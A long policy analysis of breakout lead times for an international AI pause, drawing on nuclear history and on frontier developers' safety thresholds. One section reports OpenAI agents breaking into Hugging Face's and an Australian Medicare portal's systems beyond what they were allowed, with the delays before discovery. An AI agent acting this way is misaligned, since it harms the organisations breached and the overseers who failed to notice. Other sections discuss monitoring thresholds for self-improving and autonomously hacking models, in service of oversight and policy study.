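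Other estimates of the rate range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year. Suppose a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today. After two years, the same system would need about 11,000 chips at the slower rate, or 28 at the faster one, few enough to fit in one room. Inspectors who could reliably find a site with 10,000 chips would have a good chance of finding the first system and almost no chance of finding the second.

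Researchers may disagree partly because they measure different things. Matching an old model with less compute differs from improving the best model, and an improvement may save much more compute at one scale than at another. Cunningham and colleagues count the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns and ask the companies to publish data on it. A lead time depends on how quickly the compute needed for the *dangerous* capability falls, and nobody can observe that rate before a system has the capability.

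A pause might slow this progress considerably, particularly if it banned research on more efficient training. The past rate came from a large industry that openly hired researchers and ran experiments. But a single leaked method could help every violator at once. Gan's calculation of the shrinking window includes growth in chips but not new algorithms discovered during the pause, so it could overestimate the time available.

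### When a trend breaks

A steady trend can end in a sudden jump. In Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, the Los Alamos National Laboratory researchers imagine an analyst in 2010 or 2015 who had to predict progress in several sciences. They give three cases in which a forecast from the earlier rate would have been wrong by decades:

- Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of predictions for the most complex protein structures rose from about 14% to 32%. At that rate, researchers would have had to wait until the 2070s for the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold has already reached.
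- An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations. If computers had doubled in speed every 18 months, hardware alone would not have provided that gain until 2045.
- Researchers had been finding about 2,500 new stable materials a year. An AI system found nearly 400,000, which would have taken more than a century at the old rate.

Generous and colleagues chose these examples because a breakthrough happened, so the examples don't show how often to expect one. The hardware comparison is also a weak forecast, since an analyst in 2010 could have expected software to improve too. All three jumps came from applying AI to a narrow problem with a clear test of success, and general AI research may not have an equivalent problem for a single system to solve. Still, the protein case shows that 22 years of slow progress can be a poor guide to the next five years.

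Language models also had a jump with the transformer, the design behind today's models, which made training about 10 to 50 times more efficient, according to Epoch AI. That is equal to roughly two and a half to four years of algorithmic progress at an ordinary rate of 2.5-fold a year. Developers took about two years to get from the first paper on transformers to GPT-2, so a similar discovery during a breakout might give inspectors some time to notice, unless the violator made it in secret and already had the chips to use it.

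A breakout time calculated from a smooth trend assumes that the actor makes discoveries at the average rate, so it leaves out the possibility of a lucky, large breakthrough. To include that possibility, the analyst would have to estimate how often large breakthroughs happen, and there are too few examples to do that well.

### Why real programmes are often slower

Secret programmes can also waste years, and in nuclear programmes the government that wanted the bomb was often the cause. Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* examines Iraq, China, Yugoslavia and Argentina and argues that rulers in developing countries have unintentionally slowed their own projects by undermining the professionalism of their scientists and engineers. An estimate based only on equipment would miss this, since a badly managed laboratory can have the same machines as a good one.

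Foreign help may also contribute less than it appears to. Koch's *Weapons grade* cites research by the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who found that outside assistance to nuclear programmes was often counterproductive and that many parts sold secretly were of poor quality. Libya and Iraq received a lot of help and still failed. This is less reassuring for AI, because a stolen model is an exact copy and works as well as the original. The lesson probably applies better to know-how, since a country that steals a training method may still need people who can find out why a large training run has failed.

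The scientists in a programme aren't necessarily a reliable source on its speed. Levite and Dalton explain that these scientists know the state of the work in detail but may never have assembled a complete weapon, and so may underestimate the remaining difficulties. They may also not know about foreign sabotage. Some have reasons to mislead their superiors. The Iraqi scientists who overpromised to Saddam Hussein, for example, apparently wanted approval for their plans. An intelligence service that intercepted such a promise could mistake it for inside knowledge.

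Foreign experts have different biases. Levite and Dalton point out that these experts usually come from countries that already have nuclear weapons, and tend to judge a programme by their own, sometimes decades-old, experience. They may expect a level of caution or reliability that the country they are assessing doesn't want. The same could happen in AI if staff at a leading company estimated a violator's speed from their own projects. Those projects would include safety tests and preparations for customers, which a violator could skip.

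A worst-case estimate assumes a well-run programme. Internal friction will often make a real programme much slower than that, but this doesn't make the estimate wrong as a worst case. A government that expects a breakout in six months and sees none after two years can't tell whether the other country never tried or tried and managed the project badly.

### How well have governments judged speed before?

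The first Soviet bomb is a fairly clean test of speed estimates, because the Soviet Union had decided to build one and nobody stopped it. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, US intelligence agencies thought at the end of the Second World War that the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was 1953. Leslie Groves, who had directed the US bomb project, expected it to take 20 years, and President Truman thought the Soviets would never build one. The Soviet test came in August 1949, about half as long after the war as the agencies had expected. The Jewish Policy Center, an advocacy group, says that six weeks before the test US intelligence still put it at least two years away.

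Britain made the opposite mistake about India. In July 1965 its Joint Intelligence Committee judged that India could test a first device within 12 to 18 months of deciding to. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a study of declassified American, British and West German assessments, calls this an overstatement of India's ability. India formally restarted work on nuclear devices in 1972 and took about two years to explode one, in May 1974, despite having had several more years to develop its nuclear industry. In 1969 the committee also promised ministers six months' warning of an atmospheric test, but cautioned that India could arrange a simple demonstration at short notice. Ministers did not get that warning before the 1974 explosion.

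Broader studies differ on whether overestimates or underestimates of nuclear programmes are more common. Montgomery's research covered 16 countries, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s, and found that the United States had overestimated the nuclear capabilities of nine. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper also covering 16 countries, concludes that the United States overestimated programmes much more often than it underestimated them or got them right. But Alex Bollfrass, a nuclear security researcher writing for Good Authority, reports that since the 1960s underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates. He also calculates that American and British estimates were correct well over 90% of the time.

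These findings may conflict less than they seem. Montgomery's results count countries, while Bollfrass appears to count individual assessments, so a country that analysts judged correctly for twenty years and then badly misjudged could be a failure in Montgomery's count and mostly a success in Bollfrass's. Both sets of results also include judgements about whether a country wanted a bomb. An agency can be right that a country won't build one and wrong about how long it would take, so neither set gives a correction factor that an analyst could apply to a breakout time.

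They do give some idea of when estimates go wrong. *Misunderestimation* attributes the errors mainly to policy. Koch describes how American warnings about North Korea's uranium programme became more severe in the early 2000s as relations between the two governments worsened, and Montgomery argues that intelligence work should be separate from policymaking. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* finds that agencies did not habitually exaggerate the risk of proliferation, except where they expected an arms race. That finding comes from only two target countries, India and Argentina, but it is a reason for care with American and Chinese estimates of each other's AI, since many officials in both countries believe they are in a race.

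Analysts sometimes choose the faster estimate deliberately. The CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a history of American analysis of the Soviet Union, describes a bias towards the "most plausible worst-case threat". Analysts reasoned that an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate would only mean spending too much on defence. According to the history, this reasoning wrongly treated Soviet forces as fixed, when Soviet programmes were at least partly reactions to what others did. A government that overestimates a rival's speed in AI might build more data centres to protect itself. If the rival responds by building more of its own, both countries' breakout times will fall.

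Inspections could make estimates more accurate. Bollfrass found that stricter IAEA inspection tended to go with better intelligence assessments, even where inspectors only checked the accounts of declared sites, because their presence makes secret work harder to hide. He also found that agencies judged large and complex programmes less accurately, and collecting more information did not seem to solve the problem. An AI agreement would probably face both effects. Inspectors could count chips and check how companies use them, but they would have to judge the speed of a very large commercial industry that does most of the relevant research for ordinary business reasons.

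## How much lead time is enough, and can a rule be built on it?

A lead time is long enough if other governments can discover a violation, confirm it, agree on a response and carry it out before the violator reaches the dangerous level. The 2015 Iran deal aimed for a year, and the September 2026 proposal for an AI pause aims for two to three. Neither figure comes from adding up how long those steps take. A rule based on lead time would directly address governments' need for time to respond. But the parties would have to agree on who makes the estimate, and accept a limit that can fall after they sign.

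### Time to detect, confirm, decide and act

In Gan's model of a pause, the leader stops and the follower may secretly continue. The leader can restart before the follower overtakes it if

detection delay + implementation delay < catch-up time

The detection delay runs from the start of the cheating to its discovery, and the implementation delay runs from discovery until the response takes effect. If the danger is a particular capability rather than the loss of a lead, the violator's lead time to that capability replaces the catch-up time.

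Suppose that intelligence agencies notice a suspicious site after five months. They need another month to confirm that it holds AI chips, governments take two months to agree on a response, and the leader takes two months to restart its own programme. The full response takes ten months, so a follower that needs 12 months to catch up is still two months short. A year into the pause, when growing computing power has cut the catch-up time to 8.6 months, the same response comes about six weeks too late.

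But inspectors can't count on finding a site after exactly five months. If they make a discovery every six months on average, the chance that they find a given project within six months is only 63%. The table uses Gan's catch-up times to show the chance that they find it early enough for the response to work.

| Discoveries | Time needed after discovery | Chance of a timely response, at the start | A year into the pause |
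|---|---|---|---|
| One every 6 months | 5 months | 69% | 45% |
| One every 3 months | 5 months | 90% | 70% |
| One every 6 months | 1 month | 84% | 72% |

A year into the pause, agreeing on the response in advance helps slightly more than doubling the rate of discoveries does, and it may take far fewer resources. Gan finds a similar effect on how long an agreement can last. In the main example, both countries are willing to keep pausing for 18.9 months if the leader can restart at once. This falls to 14.8 months if restarting takes one month and to 10.9 if it takes two.

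A scheduled end to the pause also limits the danger, because the leader restarts whether or not anyone has found a violation. In a 36-month pause, a follower that starts cheating after about month 32 can't catch up before the leader resumes. Short, renewable pauses would strengthen this protection. But developers who expect an agreement to lapse can spend its last months preparing for a larger effort, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

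### Why detection is not enough

Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection won't deter a violator who doesn't fear the consequences. He developed the argument in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?" Roberts (2001) summarises the article in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* and compares it with the next forty years of experience.

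Iklé distinguished restorative measures, which return the military situation to what it was before the agreement, from punitive measures, which leave the violator worse off than it was then. He expected restorative measures to be weak deterrents, because a government can tell itself "heads you lose, tails we're even" if it risks only a return to the old situation.

Restarting a paused AI programme is a restorative measure, but it still has some deterrent effect in Gan's game because the race that follows is worth 1.0 to the violator, compared with 2.5 for the pause. Gan doesn't model punishment, but it can be added to the same equations. If sanctions reduced the value of getting caught from 1.0 to zero, a 22% chance of timely detection would be enough to deter cheating, instead of 32%, and the pause could last about 30 months instead of 18.9.

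This works only if the violator believes that other countries will impose the sanctions, and Iklé doubted that they would. The injured country might not want to jeopardise long-term policies that seemed more important than punishing a past violation. He thought that sanctions would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and that people around the world would soon forget the violation. To deter cheating, governments had to show that they were willing to spend more on defence and risk a sharper arms race.

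Governments may also dispute the evidence. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but failed to convince many of its own allies. Roberts adds that other governments sometimes find it more convenient to argue about American evidence than to act on it. Even governments that accept the evidence may do little if the violation doesn't threaten them. Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members showed little in Iraq's.

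An AI agreement could have one advantage, since a system that might escape human control would threaten every member. But the evidence would probably be harder to present. A government might have to rely on electricity readings, chip records or an informant inside a company, and it may not want to reveal any of them, so confirmation could take longer than detection.

The record isn't all bad. Robert Gallucci, the American negotiator in the North Korean nuclear crisis of the 1990s, said sanctions were instrumental in getting North Korea's leaders to make the decisions Washington wanted. North Korea still built nuclear weapons later.

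### How long discovery took in two incidents

Two incidents in 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computer systems, give some idea of how long these steps take.

The main attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It later acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

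The other incident took much longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, early on 19 June. It was still 18 June in the United States, the date Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

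| Event | Date in Australia | Days since entry |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency in charge | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| They confirm the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 92 |

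Of the 92 days, 83 passed before the Australian government received any warning. Its own systems had not detected the breach, and *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that an investigation would examine why.

Neither case tests treaty inspection, because nobody was looking for a violation of a capability limit and OpenAI did not intend what its agents did. Inspectors with access to data centres might find a violation faster, while a government hiding a project might delay discovery for longer. Still, three months is a useful figure to compare with a lead time. A discovery delay of that length would use up a quarter of a 12-month lead time, and all of the roughly three months that a developer at full speed needs for the second half of Gan's capability scale.

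### One year, two to three years, and four months

Supporters of the Iran deal said its 12-month buffer would give other countries time to respond to a dash for a bomb, according to the Arms Control Association. Critics objected that the buffer would last only for the deal's first decade. A year was reasonable for declared plants because inspectors visited them and would probably have noticed a dash early, leaving most of the year for diplomacy, sanctions or force.

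The September 2026 proposal calls for more time because AI progress is harder to predict than uranium enrichment. The aim is to be confident that the true breakout time is at least a year, so that slow institutions can react. The proposal notes that many organisations hold their top-level meetings once a year. It treats a threefold overestimate as tolerable if three years turns out to be one, but not if one year turns out to be four months. The choice is, by the proposal's own account, somewhat arbitrary.

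Both of those examples involve an error of a factor of three. If errors that large are plausible, the true breakout time could be only eight months when the estimate is two years, which fails the proposal's own test. Only an estimate of three years, the upper end of the range, would still leave at least one year. Two years would be enough if estimates were never wrong by more than a factor of two, but lead times calculated from METR's data alone differed by slightly more than that, depending on which years the analyst used.

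*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* derives a much shorter period, four months, for a different purpose. It is the notice that a country would have to give before leaving an agreement. In the paper's scenario, a country outside the agreement has been far behind but obtains enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit and starts to build a data centre for them. Members need to be free to resume their own work before this country catches up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the notice period should be no longer than that. Other researchers had analysed 86 international agreements, and about 28% of these had notice periods of four months or less.

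So the four months are a maximum, whereas the Iran and AI pause targets are minimums. The four months also leave no time to detect the construction. If the members notice it after two months and then give four months' notice, they remain bound for two months after the data centre is finished. They would still have some margin, because the outsider would have to train its model. The paper assumes that members can't reliably predict or prevent such construction and that data centres won't become quicker to build.

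A short notice period also creates a lawful way to break out. A member can announce that it is leaving, wait four months and then advance openly. The other members get those four months plus the lead time from the permitted level, and they don't have to detect anything. That is a comfortable warning if the lead time is two years, but if it is three months, they have only seven months.

### A limit that follows the lead time

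The September 2026 proposal would let negotiators reach their chosen breakout time with different combinations of permitted models and chips. They could allow better models if they allowed fewer chips.

Suppose the target lead time is 24 months, and a violator with 100,000 chips would need 24 months starting from model A but only 12 starting from a stronger model B. Negotiators could ban B, or they could permit it and cut the number of chips enough to halve the speed of research. The size of the cut needed depends on the research elasticity.

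| Research elasticity | Chips that give 24 months from model B |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25,000 |
| 0.7 | 37,000 |
| 1 | 50,000 |

The rule is attractive because it lets a country choose between giving up chips to keep its best model and accepting weaker models to keep its data centres. A fixed limit on models or chips doesn't allow this choice and goes out of date as methods improve. But nobody knows the right elasticity, and the choice between 0.5 and 1 changes the number of chips a country may own by a factor of two. Each side would therefore have a reason to argue for the value that suited it.

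The same reasoning applies when somebody leaks a better training method. In the proposal's example, the leak improves efficiency by 20%, so the overseers order the deletion of the best permitted model. A smaller step might be enough. If the new method works like having 20% more chips, cutting everyone's chips by a sixth cancels it out, whatever the elasticity. But if a leak made chips ten times as effective, at an elasticity of 0.5 it would reduce a breakout time of 24 months to less than eight, and the overseers would have to remove nine tenths of the chips to restore it.

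Reaching the three-year target would also be difficult. The proposal's author believes that at current rates full self-improvement is only one to two years away, and that the best open-weight models are six to eight months behind the leading closed ones. The author's instinct is therefore to delete at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1. But the open-weight models would remain, so on these figures deletion can't raise the breakout time above about 18 to 32 months. Reaching three years would also require cutting a violator's chips by between a fifth and three quarters, assuming an elasticity of 0.5.

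### Who makes the estimate, and who accepts the result?

The countries that know most about how fast AI research can go also have the most to lose from a strict limit. A country with the strongest models would prefer a long lead-time estimate, because a short one could force it to give up those models. A short estimate would help a country with no models above the lower limit, since it would lose nothing and gain on its rival.

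An independent panel of experts could make the estimate, but governments might resist one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* discusses a panel that would decide when to relax an agreement, and notes that governments could weigh the various risks differently from the experts, or be more or less cautious overall. They might also see the panel as a limit on their sovereignty and refuse to join. A panel that could order the deletion of models would probably meet more resistance than one that could relax restrictions.

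A treaty could instead contain a fixed formula based on the number of chips and the best permitted model, which experts would revise once a year. Governments would know in advance what they would have to give up for each change. The formula could still be wrong, and it would be awkward to check. The United States reportedly tested the assumptions behind its breakout estimates by running its own cascade of IR-1 centrifuges, the type Iran uses. A similar test for AI would give a team a permitted model and a fixed number of chips and measure how fast it progressed, but the agreement bans that research. A safer test could start from much older models, although the speed of progress from those may be a poor guide to speed near the frontier.

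A limit that can fall also gives a country that is behind a reason to leak efficient methods. The leak would speed up its own research and might force its rival to delete a model. A company that expected to lose its best model would have a reason to hide a copy.

Negotiators could reduce these problems by starting with a margin. If the agreement guarantees 24 months but the first limit provides 36, the overseers don't have to change anything until research becomes 50% faster. Small leaks would then have no effect on anyone's models. But the limit would have to be stricter at the start, when support for the agreement may be weakest.

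Some losses of lead time are permanent. Overseers can't make researchers forget a published method, and they would struggle to prove that nobody had kept a copy of a deleted model. The Arms Control Association makes a similar point about Iran, where restrictions could lengthen the time to a bomb but couldn't undo what Iranian scientists already knew. Chips are easier to count and remove, so a rule that holds the breakout time constant has to keep lowering the chip limit as knowledge spreads. At some point the limit would affect ordinary businesses and universities.

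### Does a short estimate invite an attack?

Critics worry that breakout estimates make war more likely. The Arms Control Association argued in 2020 that focusing on breakout creates the impression that a country must be stopped before it has enough material for one bomb, and that governments may use this impression to justify a military strike. It warned that a strike would only delay Iran's programme and could persuade its leaders that they needed a bomb to deter another attack.

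Under the response-time condition, a government faces more pressure to act early as its rival's lead time shrinks. Suppose the government needs one month to confirm a violation, two to decide and one to act. If the rival's lead time is 12 months, the government can wait up to eight months for evidence. If the lead time is four months, it has to start responding on the day the violation begins. At three months, a response that starts only after a violation comes too late, and the government has to choose between accepting the danger and attacking a country that has not broken any rule.

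A lead-time estimate that is too low creates the same pressure as a truly short lead time. Analysts who choose low estimates out of caution reduce the risk of a surprise but may increase the risk of an unnecessary attack.

A country can also shorten its breakout time as a negotiating tactic. When Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, it told inspectors in advance and said it would return to compliance if the other parties met their obligations on sanctions relief. The Arms Control Association concluded in 2020 that there was still time to influence Iran despite the shorter breakout time.

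This supports setting a long lead time as the target, since a government with two years to respond has little reason to attack on suspicion. It also supports keeping the estimate separate from the decision to use force. A treaty could require extra inspections, fewer chips and urgent talks when the estimated lead time is short, and permit stronger measures only after a confirmed violation.

Some threat of force may still be necessary, because a violator who expects only talks has little to fear. The September 2026 proposal would allow attacks on the data centres of particularly harmful violators. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* uses the nuclear case as a warning about how much enforcement can require. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.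 Enforcement was at least partly possible because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium. AI chips may be a weaker bottleneck if the number needed for a dangerous system keeps falling.

### Using the time to prepare society

All of these responses are meant to stop the actor. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner proposes using the time to prepare for misuse instead. She calls the gap between the best models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can strengthen their defences.

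Toner assumes there are enough terrorists and criminals in the world that somebody will try to use AI for a massively harmful attack, so nobody has to estimate one country's intentions or catch it cheating. The important question is when the capability will become cheap enough for such people to use.

Toner's argument depends on the falling cost of reproducing a given level of performance, even as the best models become more expensive to train. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. Export controls can limit who builds the largest clusters, but they can't stop people from putting eight chips in a basement. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until the traces in a large plot of land were enough. Inspections in that world would become increasingly invasive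 while catching less and less.

Toner suggests using the time, for example, to help power and water companies improve their security, build new defences into common software before attackers get the same tools, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. Toner offers these as a sketch rather than as expert recommendations. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had earlier argued for the same general approach in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent, and they expect controls on development to become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

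The buffer has its own version of the response-time condition:

time needed to adapt < warning before the capability appears + delay before it becomes widely available

Suppose tests give six months' warning before any model fully has a dangerous hacking ability, and open-weight models match it six months later. Defenders then have a year, but if replacing vulnerable software in hospitals takes two, many hospitals will still be exposed when attackers get the ability. Governments can add time at either end, since better tests give earlier warning and companies can delay releasing open-weight models. Toner supports limited delays of this kind but opposes trying to stop the spread of such abilities permanently.

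Adaptation still helps if it comes late. If half the hospitals have replaced their software, an attacker can do less damage, whereas a government that responds to a breakout one month too late may achieve nothing. Adaptation also gives no one a reason to bomb a data centre.

But the buffer may be too short. In recent measurements, the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber attacks, and vaccines and infrastructure usually take longer than that to develop. Toner accepts that the strategy could fail if AI advances very quickly, several new threats arrive together, or someone finds a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking. Toner also excludes AI systems that escape human control, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

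The September 2026 proposal uses a single breakout time for both kinds of danger. For biological attacks, a pause would mainly give time to build defences, so the target breakout time should depend on how long vaccines, DNA screening and disease monitoring take. For full self-improvement there may be no defence to build, so the target should depend on how quickly governments can find and stop a violator.

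## Do AI developers' thresholds already contain a lead time?

The policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind contain a kind of lead time, because the companies test their models for signs that a dangerous capability is close and aim to start work on safeguards before a model has it. None of the current policies specifies how many months this lead time should last. They assume a developer that is still advancing and wants to know how close it is to the threshold, so that it has time to prepare safeguards. The parties to a treaty need lead time for a different purpose, which is to catch a violator.

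A short warning is also less of a problem for a cooperative developer. A violator won't wait for inspectors to finish, but a company that is willing to stop can pause training when a test result triggers a warning and resume once its safeguards are ready, so even a few days' notice may be enough.

### Testing intervals and safety margins

A company that wants to keep training while it prepares has to raise the alarm earlier. Its tests give enough warning if

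safety margin ≥ time between tests + time needed to prepare safeguards

The safety margin here is the time a model would take to get from the alarm level to the threshold at the present rate of improvement. If a company tests every three months and needs four months to build its safeguards, the margin has to be at least seven months, because a model could pass the alarm level the day after a test and go unnoticed for three months.

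Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. In its public record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one area were not explicitly designed to establish this buffer, because its techniques couldn't predict it with confidence. One round of tests also finished three days after the three-month deadline. In October 2024 the company dropped the fixed buffer and extended the interval to six months, arguing that three months left teams too little time to improve their tests.

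A longer interval between tests is riskier if progress accelerates. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, or threefold in six months, which is well within a sixfold buffer. If progress doubled in speed, effective compute would grow 81-fold a year, or ninefold in six months, and a model could use up the buffer between two tests. The 2024 policy also required a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which would have led to a test before the buffer ran out, but only for improvements that the company could measure as compute.

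The current policy sets a reporting schedule instead. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than the models it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, which can be after staff have started using the model.

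Google DeepMind describes its early-warning system in the most detail. Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run its tests often enough to have notice before a model reached a dangerous level. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical capability levels, in case a model reaches a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up and this safety buffer is no longer adequate, the company may test more often or adjust the alerts. This is close to a lead-time rule, but the framework doesn't give the size of the buffer.

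When a model sets off an alert, Google DeepMind assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If the company decides that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from that level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. That makes sense if the threshold was badly calibrated, but it also lets the company change a threshold after a model has reached it. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

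Google DeepMind has also changed what it would do if safeguards weren't ready. Under its first framework, it would either pause further deployment or development, or take extra steps such as more precise tests. The 2026 version requires acceptable safeguards before external release and, for models that automate or accelerate AI research, before high-risk internal use. It does not require these deployment safeguards before further development, although it has separate requirements for protecting model weights.

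OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two levels of danger instead of a numerical margin. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. For AI that improves itself, the High level is partly meant to give OpenAI time. The company expects to need large investments in safety and security by the Critical level, and wants to have made significant progress on them when a model reaches High. The framework doesn't estimate how long OpenAI would have between High and Critical.

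Companies can also gain time by taking precautions when tests are inconclusive. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but acknowledged that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that ruling it out required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. With this approach, a company acts earlier when it is less certain, but it may spend a lot of effort on models that turn out to be well below the threshold.

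### Thresholds written as speeds

All three companies have a threshold for AI that automates or accelerates AI research, defined partly by the speed of progress. Crossing it would shorten the time to every other threshold. For example, a 12-month margin before a biological-weapons threshold would last six months if progress became twice as fast, and about ten weeks if it became five times as fast.

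| Company | Definition by speed | Definition by ability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Critical) | A generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustainably for several months | A superhuman research-scientist agent |
| Anthropic | Twice the baseline rate of progress, plausibly due in large part to automated research | Models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five |
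| Google DeepMind | AI progress substantially faster than historical rates because of a model's help | A model that could do the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost |

OpenAI gives the example of progress equivalent to that from its model o1 to o3 taking only four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 speed. By the time OpenAI has confirmed the acceleration, it will have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 speed if "several months" means three, or 30 months if it means six. In either case, models could cross other thresholds before OpenAI had to halt under this one.

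A critic of the framework makes a similar calculation and objects that OpenAI's threshold can't be measured. The framework does not define a generation of improvement or "several" months, and it gives no test for whether two improvements are equivalent or for a superhuman research scientist. The critic points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, outside organisations tested the model's biological and cyber capabilities but not its capacity for self-improvement.

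Even with better definitions, the speed would be hard to measure. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance every 4.5 to 14.3 months (95% confidence interval). Suppose an analyst compares two periods and the estimate for each has this much independent uncertainty. A true fivefold acceleration would look like one between twofold and elevenfold, so the analyst would see that progress had sped up, but a true doubling could look like anything from a slight slowdown to a more than fourfold acceleration.

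Anthropic's doubling threshold should therefore give an earlier warning than OpenAI's fivefold one, but it is easier to miss or to trigger by mistake. It also applies whether the company observes a doubling or only expects one, which could save months of waiting for data but leaves more to the company's judgement.

The critic proposes halting when an independent body determines that METR's time horizon has reached two months. This threshold would be easier to state than a fivefold acceleration, but it is far above the range METR can currently measure reliably.

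Anthropic has changed its definition twice since it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The February version referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which could mean either that capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. In April the company clarified that it meant capabilities. This makes the threshold harder to reach, because doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

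The July revision excludes AI assistance that only offsets a slowdown elsewhere. If progress would have fallen to half its old speed because new ideas had become harder to find, but AI assistance kept it at the old speed, AI would have doubled the rate of progress compared with no assistance. The threshold wouldn't count this, because the observed rate had not risen. Anthropic argues that such a trend might continue unchanged, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

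This reasoning works as long as the slowdown continues. If the company bought many more chips, or someone found a new line of research, progress could suddenly speed up, because AI would already be doing much of the work. A company that watched only the overall rate of progress might get little warning. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

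In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. These are the company's own figures, and its own models made the ratings. Both findings can be true, since a model can take over a large share of the work without doubling the overall pace, especially if chips or experiments are the bottleneck.

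The 26% figure is also weak evidence of how soon Claude could replace all the company's researchers, although the rising share is a reason to prepare. If the share kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach 100% about 18 months after August. If it kept multiplying at the same rate, it would get there in less than three months. Neither projection is very plausible, because the company probably hands over the easiest work first, and humans still supervise the work that Claude leads.

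### From "High" to "Critical" in 208 days

OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds are an example of this kind of warning. The company first treated a launch as High in February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, and declared another model, Astra, Critical seven months later.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first "High" launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High | 0 |
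| 7 August | It cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | 183 |
| 18 August | Astra work remains paused, and OpenAI is rewriting its framework | 194 |
| 1 September | It declares Astra Critical | 208 |

In hindsight, the February launch gave OpenAI almost seven months' notice. But the framework included no estimate of the time from High to Critical, so nobody could have derived that figure from the threshold in February. The 208 days are also the time between two company decisions, which isn't necessarily the time Astra took to get from one capability level to the other. The first decision was precautionary, and Astra may have had the Critical capability for some time before OpenAI confirmed it.

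The warning time for Astra itself was much shorter. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached its conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days. Astra already existed by then, so the tests might have detected a capability it already had. After another 25 days of evaluation, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

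A fixed six-month testing interval would have been too long here. If a company had tested its best model just after the February launch and waited six months to test again, its best model would have been High at the first test and possibly Critical at the second. OpenAI was testing a model still in development, so it could respond before release, but training and testing had already exposed its own systems to whatever Astra could do.

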